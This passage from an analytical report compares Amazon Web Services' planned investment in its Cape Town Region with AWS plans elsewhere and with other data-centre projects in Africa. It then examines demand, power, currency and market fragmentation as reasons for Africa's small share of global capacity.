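Another way to correct for this is to add AWS's running costs worldwide. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $83.1 billion, of which $21.5 billion was depreciation on things it had already bought. Adding the remaining $61.7 billion to the $96.5 billion of new property and equipment gives about $158 billion, and Cape Town's share of that is 0.14%. That share is probably a little too low, since the worldwide expenses include costs such as marketing that AWS would not attribute to any one Region.

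AWS published its R30.4 billion plan for South Africa in April 2023. By 2025 it was adding nearly four times as much property and equipment a year worldwide as in 2023, but the South African figure had not changed. Unless AWS has spent more in Cape Town than it planned, the Region's share of its worldwide investment has fallen by about three quarters.

In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that its worldwide purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion in a year, mainly because of AI. Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year. At that pace, Amazon takes less than 12 hours to install 3,000 chips, the number of Nvidia GPUs that Cassava Technologies had running in South Africa in mid-2026.

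At the end of 2025, 73% of Amazon's property, equipment and leased buildings by value was in the United States, and no other country had as much as 10%.

### AWS's plans in other countries

AWS announced in March 2024 that it would invest more than $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia and open a Region there in 2026. In September 2026 the opening was still on schedule for December (Rijo, 2026, *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*). AWS gave no end date for the spending, so a yearly rate can't be calculated. The total is about $150 for each of Saudi Arabia's roughly 35 million people, compared with $24 per South African from the $1.5 billion.

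AWS also plans to provide up to 50 megawatts of AI computing in Saudi Arabia by 2028 with HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the Saudi state. In November 2025 the two companies described a plan for up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh. Fifty megawatts split among that many chips is about 333 watts each, far less than Nvidia's newest chips use, so the 2028 target probably covers only part of the earlier plan. AWS has published no comparable target for AI computing in Cape Town.

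AWS's plans for France, Israel and Brazil are easier to compare because they cover stated periods. AWS published the French figure in 2022 and the Israeli figure in 2023. In September 2024 it announced R$10.1 billion (about $1.8 billion) for Brazil through 2034. The table uses rounded population and GDP figures for 2024 and approximate exchange rates.

| Country | Plan | Average per year | Per person per year | Per $1 million of GDP |
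|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $1.5bn, 2023–2029 | $214m | $3.40 | $540 |
| Brazil | $1.8bn, 2024–2034 | $164m | $0.80 | $75 |
| France | €6bn, 2017–2031 | $430m | $6.30 | $140 |
| Israel | ILS 26.6bn, 2023–2037 | $480m | $48 | $890 |

South Africa compares fairly well on these measures. It receives about half as much per person as France, but nearly four times as much relative to the size of its economy. It is ahead of Brazil on both, although AWS had already spent heavily in São Paulo, where it has had a Region since 2011. AWS may have increased any of these planned amounts since publishing them.

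The result is very different if the money is for all of Africa, as the 2026 headlines suggested. Divided among about 1.5 billion people, $214 million a year is 14 cents each. It is only about $70 per $1 million of the continent's GDP.

The newest plans are much larger. For India, Rijo mentions a $48 billion package through 2030, which an earlier article's headline attributes to Amazon, not to AWS alone. Because Amazon also has a large shopping and delivery business in India, the figure is not directly comparable with Cape Town's. If the package covers the five years from 2026, it averages $9.6 billion a year, about 45 times the annual average of the South African plan.

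### What other companies have built and promised in Africa

The table separates what companies have built or spent from what they have only planned.

| Company and place | Built or spent | Planned, with a date | Stalled or without a firm date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, South Africa | R20.4bn by March 2025 | R5.4bn more by the end of 2027 | – |
| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | No construction | – | $1bn first phase, due in May 2026, stalled |
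| Google, Johannesburg | Region open | – | – |
| Oracle, Johannesburg | Region open | – | – |
| Equinix, South Africa | 4 MW in Johannesburg, R890m of land | – | 24 MW in Johannesburg, 160 MW of further capacity |
| Cassava, South Africa | 3,000 Nvidia GPUs | – | Sites in other African countries |
| Airtel, Kenya | Under construction | 44 MW by July 2027 | – |

#### Microsoft in South Africa

Microsoft is AWS's closest rival in South Africa. In March 2025 it announced that it would spend a further R5.4 billion (then worth $297 million) by the end of 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Plans $297 Million South Africa AI Investment* (2025). This averages about R1.9 billion a year, less than half the R4.3 billion a year that AWS plans to spend.

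Microsoft, however, had been spending faster than AWS. Engineering News' *Microsoft announces a further R5.4bn investment in South Africa* reports that it had invested R20.4 billion over the previous three years, or R6.8 billion a year. If AWS spent its R30.4 billion at an even pace, its total since 2018 would have reached about R25 billion by March 2025. The two companies therefore appear to have invested similar amounts, though AWS's figure includes running costs and Microsoft's may not.

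In May 2026, Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that Microsoft had announced $329 million for South Africa that April. Briefly News' *Microsoft Invests R5.4 Billion in South Africa's Cloud Infrastructure* shows that this was the R5.4 billion Microsoft had pledged in March 2025. The dollar value was $32 million higher because the rand had strengthened.

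Microsoft will spend the money on land, more reliable power and water, and extra capacity in existing data centres. Its president, Brad Smith, also said that the investment would bring GPUs and that South Africa was getting more than its share of them, Gibson reported. If Microsoft meets its 2027 target, it could offer modern AI computing inside the country before AWS does.

#### Microsoft in Kenya

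In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, Kenya. It was to run on geothermal power and open in May 2026, but two years after the announcement the companies had not broken ground.

Ruto blamed a lack of electricity, saying that the project would need a third of Kenya's roughly 3,000 megawatts of generating capacity and that switching it on would mean cutting off half the country. The one-third figure refers to the companies' long-term aim of 1,000 megawatts. The first phase was only 100 megawatts, according to the business news site Khusoko. That is about 3% of Kenya's capacity. Ruto was also arguing for a $38 billion programme of energy and other projects at the time, and the data centre's power needs supported his case.

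Money is a better explanation for the failure of the first phase. *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Microsoft and G42 asked Kenya's government to pay for a certain amount of computing every year, and that the talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. Semafor separately reported that Kenya's Treasury had not approved the funding.

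The project has not been officially cancelled. John Tanui, a Kenyan official, said that the plans had "not failed or withdrawn", PC Gamer reported, and Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might build something smaller. But in September Whitehead (2026) still called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project" in the headline of *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*. A month later Microsoft told staff in Nairobi that it was closing its engineering operations there, according to *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026). The development centre employs software developers, so its closure does not directly affect the data centre project.

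#### Google, Oracle and Cassava

Oracle opened its Johannesburg region in January 2022, Moyo reported, and Google opened one in the same city in January 2024. Customers can already use both. In 2021 Google promised to invest $1 billion in Africa over five years, but that sum also covered an undersea cable and support for start-ups, so the region's cost cannot be inferred from it.

Cassava has thousands of modern AI chips working in South Africa, which puts it ahead of the American cloud companies in that respect. In 2025 it announced plans for more sites in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, but these should not count as capacity until their chips are running.

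#### Equinix

Equinix rents out space, power and cooling to companies that install their own servers. In December 2022, it announced a $160 million investment in its first Johannesburg data centre (Equinix, 2022), which opened in October 2024 with 700 of a planned 3,475 cabinets (Equinix, 2024).

In April 2026 the company described a R7.5 billion ($438 million) plan for South Africa. It had bought R890 million of land in Johannesburg and Cape Town and wanted to add 160 megawatts, according to Prinsloo (2026), in *US tech giant from Silicon Valley buys R890 million worth of land*. The land accounts for about 12% of the R7.5 billion.

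That budget works out at about $2.7 million per megawatt, while the first phase in Kenya would have cost $10 million per megawatt. Servers may account for part of the gap, since Equinix's customers buy their own, and the R7.5 billion may pay for only some of the 160 megawatts.

Jardim (2026) reported in *Data centres key to South Africa's economic growth* that Equinix had completed 4 megawatts in Johannesburg by August and planned to reach 24. The company was holding off on developing its newly bought land, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Equinix Scales Johannesburg Data Centre to 24MW*. TechCentral's *Green light for massive new Cape Town data centres* (2026) reported that the project approved by Cape Town's planning tribunal would demand almost as much power as Teraco's total capacity. Planning permission lets Equinix build when customers appear but does not oblige it to.

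#### Newer projects

Airtel's $150 million data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi, is under construction, but the company has delayed its completion from early 2027 to July 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City*. Its planned capacity of 44 megawatts is less than half that of the first phase at Olkaria.

The mobile operator Vodacom has a $1 billion AI data centre venture in Egypt, about 30% of which belongs to Vodafone Egypt. The company is considering South Africa and Kenya as its next hubs, according to *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt* (McLeod, 2026). The Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a data centre in Mombasa that would cost $1.5 billion, the same as AWS's entire commitment (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*).

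### Why Africa's share is small

Africa has about 409 megawatts of working data centre capacity, less than 1% of the world total, and another 172 megawatts under construction, according to figures Prinsloo quotes from the research firm BloombergNEF. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) puts the share at 0.6%. The continent produces about 3% of global GDP and has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

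South Africa has about three quarters of Africa's data centre capacity. On Africa Confidential's figure, that is around 0.45% of the world total, roughly in line with the country's 0.4% share of world GDP. The rest of Africa has about 0.15% of world capacity and 2.5% of world GDP. Africa's shortfall in capacity relative to GDP is therefore almost entirely outside South Africa, although data centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town also serve customers in other countries.

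#### Demand and incomes

A provider has to buy land, buildings and servers before it earns anything, so it needs to be fairly sure it will find customers. In much of Africa, few people are online and many businesses cannot afford much computing. Sandile Dube, who runs Equinix in South Africa, told Jardim that the company's growth depends mainly on customer demand. Microsoft's request for guaranteed payments in Kenya suggests the same concern, since a company that expected to fill its data centre with private customers would have less need for a government guarantee.

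South Africa has more large businesses that already pay for computing. Chris Erasmus of AWS told Moyo in 2022 that the country's outsourcing industry, relatively low labour costs and improving infrastructure also attracted data centres.

#### Power

An unreliable grid adds the cost of generators and fuel, and TechCentral lists power supply among the risks for investors in African data centres. Even a reliable grid limits the size of a site if the grid is small. Airtel's 44 megawatts would be about 1.5% of Kenya's generating capacity, while the full Olkaria project would have needed a third of it. Amaco proposes to avoid the problem by running its Mombasa site without any power from the national grid.

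Experts quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) prefer smaller sites. These are easier to power and finance, and a company can expand them as demand grows. But they cost more per server because each site needs its own security, staff and backup equipment.

A shortage of power is a weaker explanation for AWS's modest plan in South Africa, where Eskom had a large surplus of electricity by late 2026. AWS made the plan in 2023, during severe load shedding, but has not announced a larger one since the power cuts stopped.

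#### Currency risk

Data centre companies buy most of their servers in dollars, while African customers earn rand, naira or shillings. If a provider charges in local currency, it loses money when that currency falls. AWS charges in dollars, so its customers bear that risk instead.

Nigeria's naira lost about two thirds of its value against the dollar in the year from June 2023, so a company whose AWS bill stayed the same in dollars needed roughly three times as many naira to pay it. Customers who fear another fall may rent less or choose a local provider, which would give foreign companies less reason to build data centres.

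#### Many separate markets

A company with data centres in Frankfurt can serve the whole European Union under one main privacy law and over short, fast connections. Africa has 54 countries with their own laws, currencies and electricity grids, and its largest markets are thousands of kilometres apart. Equinix told TechCentral that it would need several hubs, first in Lagos and Johannesburg and later in Nairobi.

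Demand divided between countries is a particular problem for AWS because a Region needs several Availability Zones, which makes it expensive even if there are few customers at first. Nigeria or Kenya may have enough demand for a Local Zone but not for a Region, and their combined demand does not help much if customers want their data nearby or in their own country.

AWS has less reason to build locally for AI than for ordinary cloud services, because Bedrock can answer African customers' requests from other continents with little extra delay. Jassy said in October that customers were taking new AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. While that lasts, AWS has little commercial reason to send new chips to Cape Town and wait for demand to grow when it can rent them out immediately in Regions where customers are already waiting.
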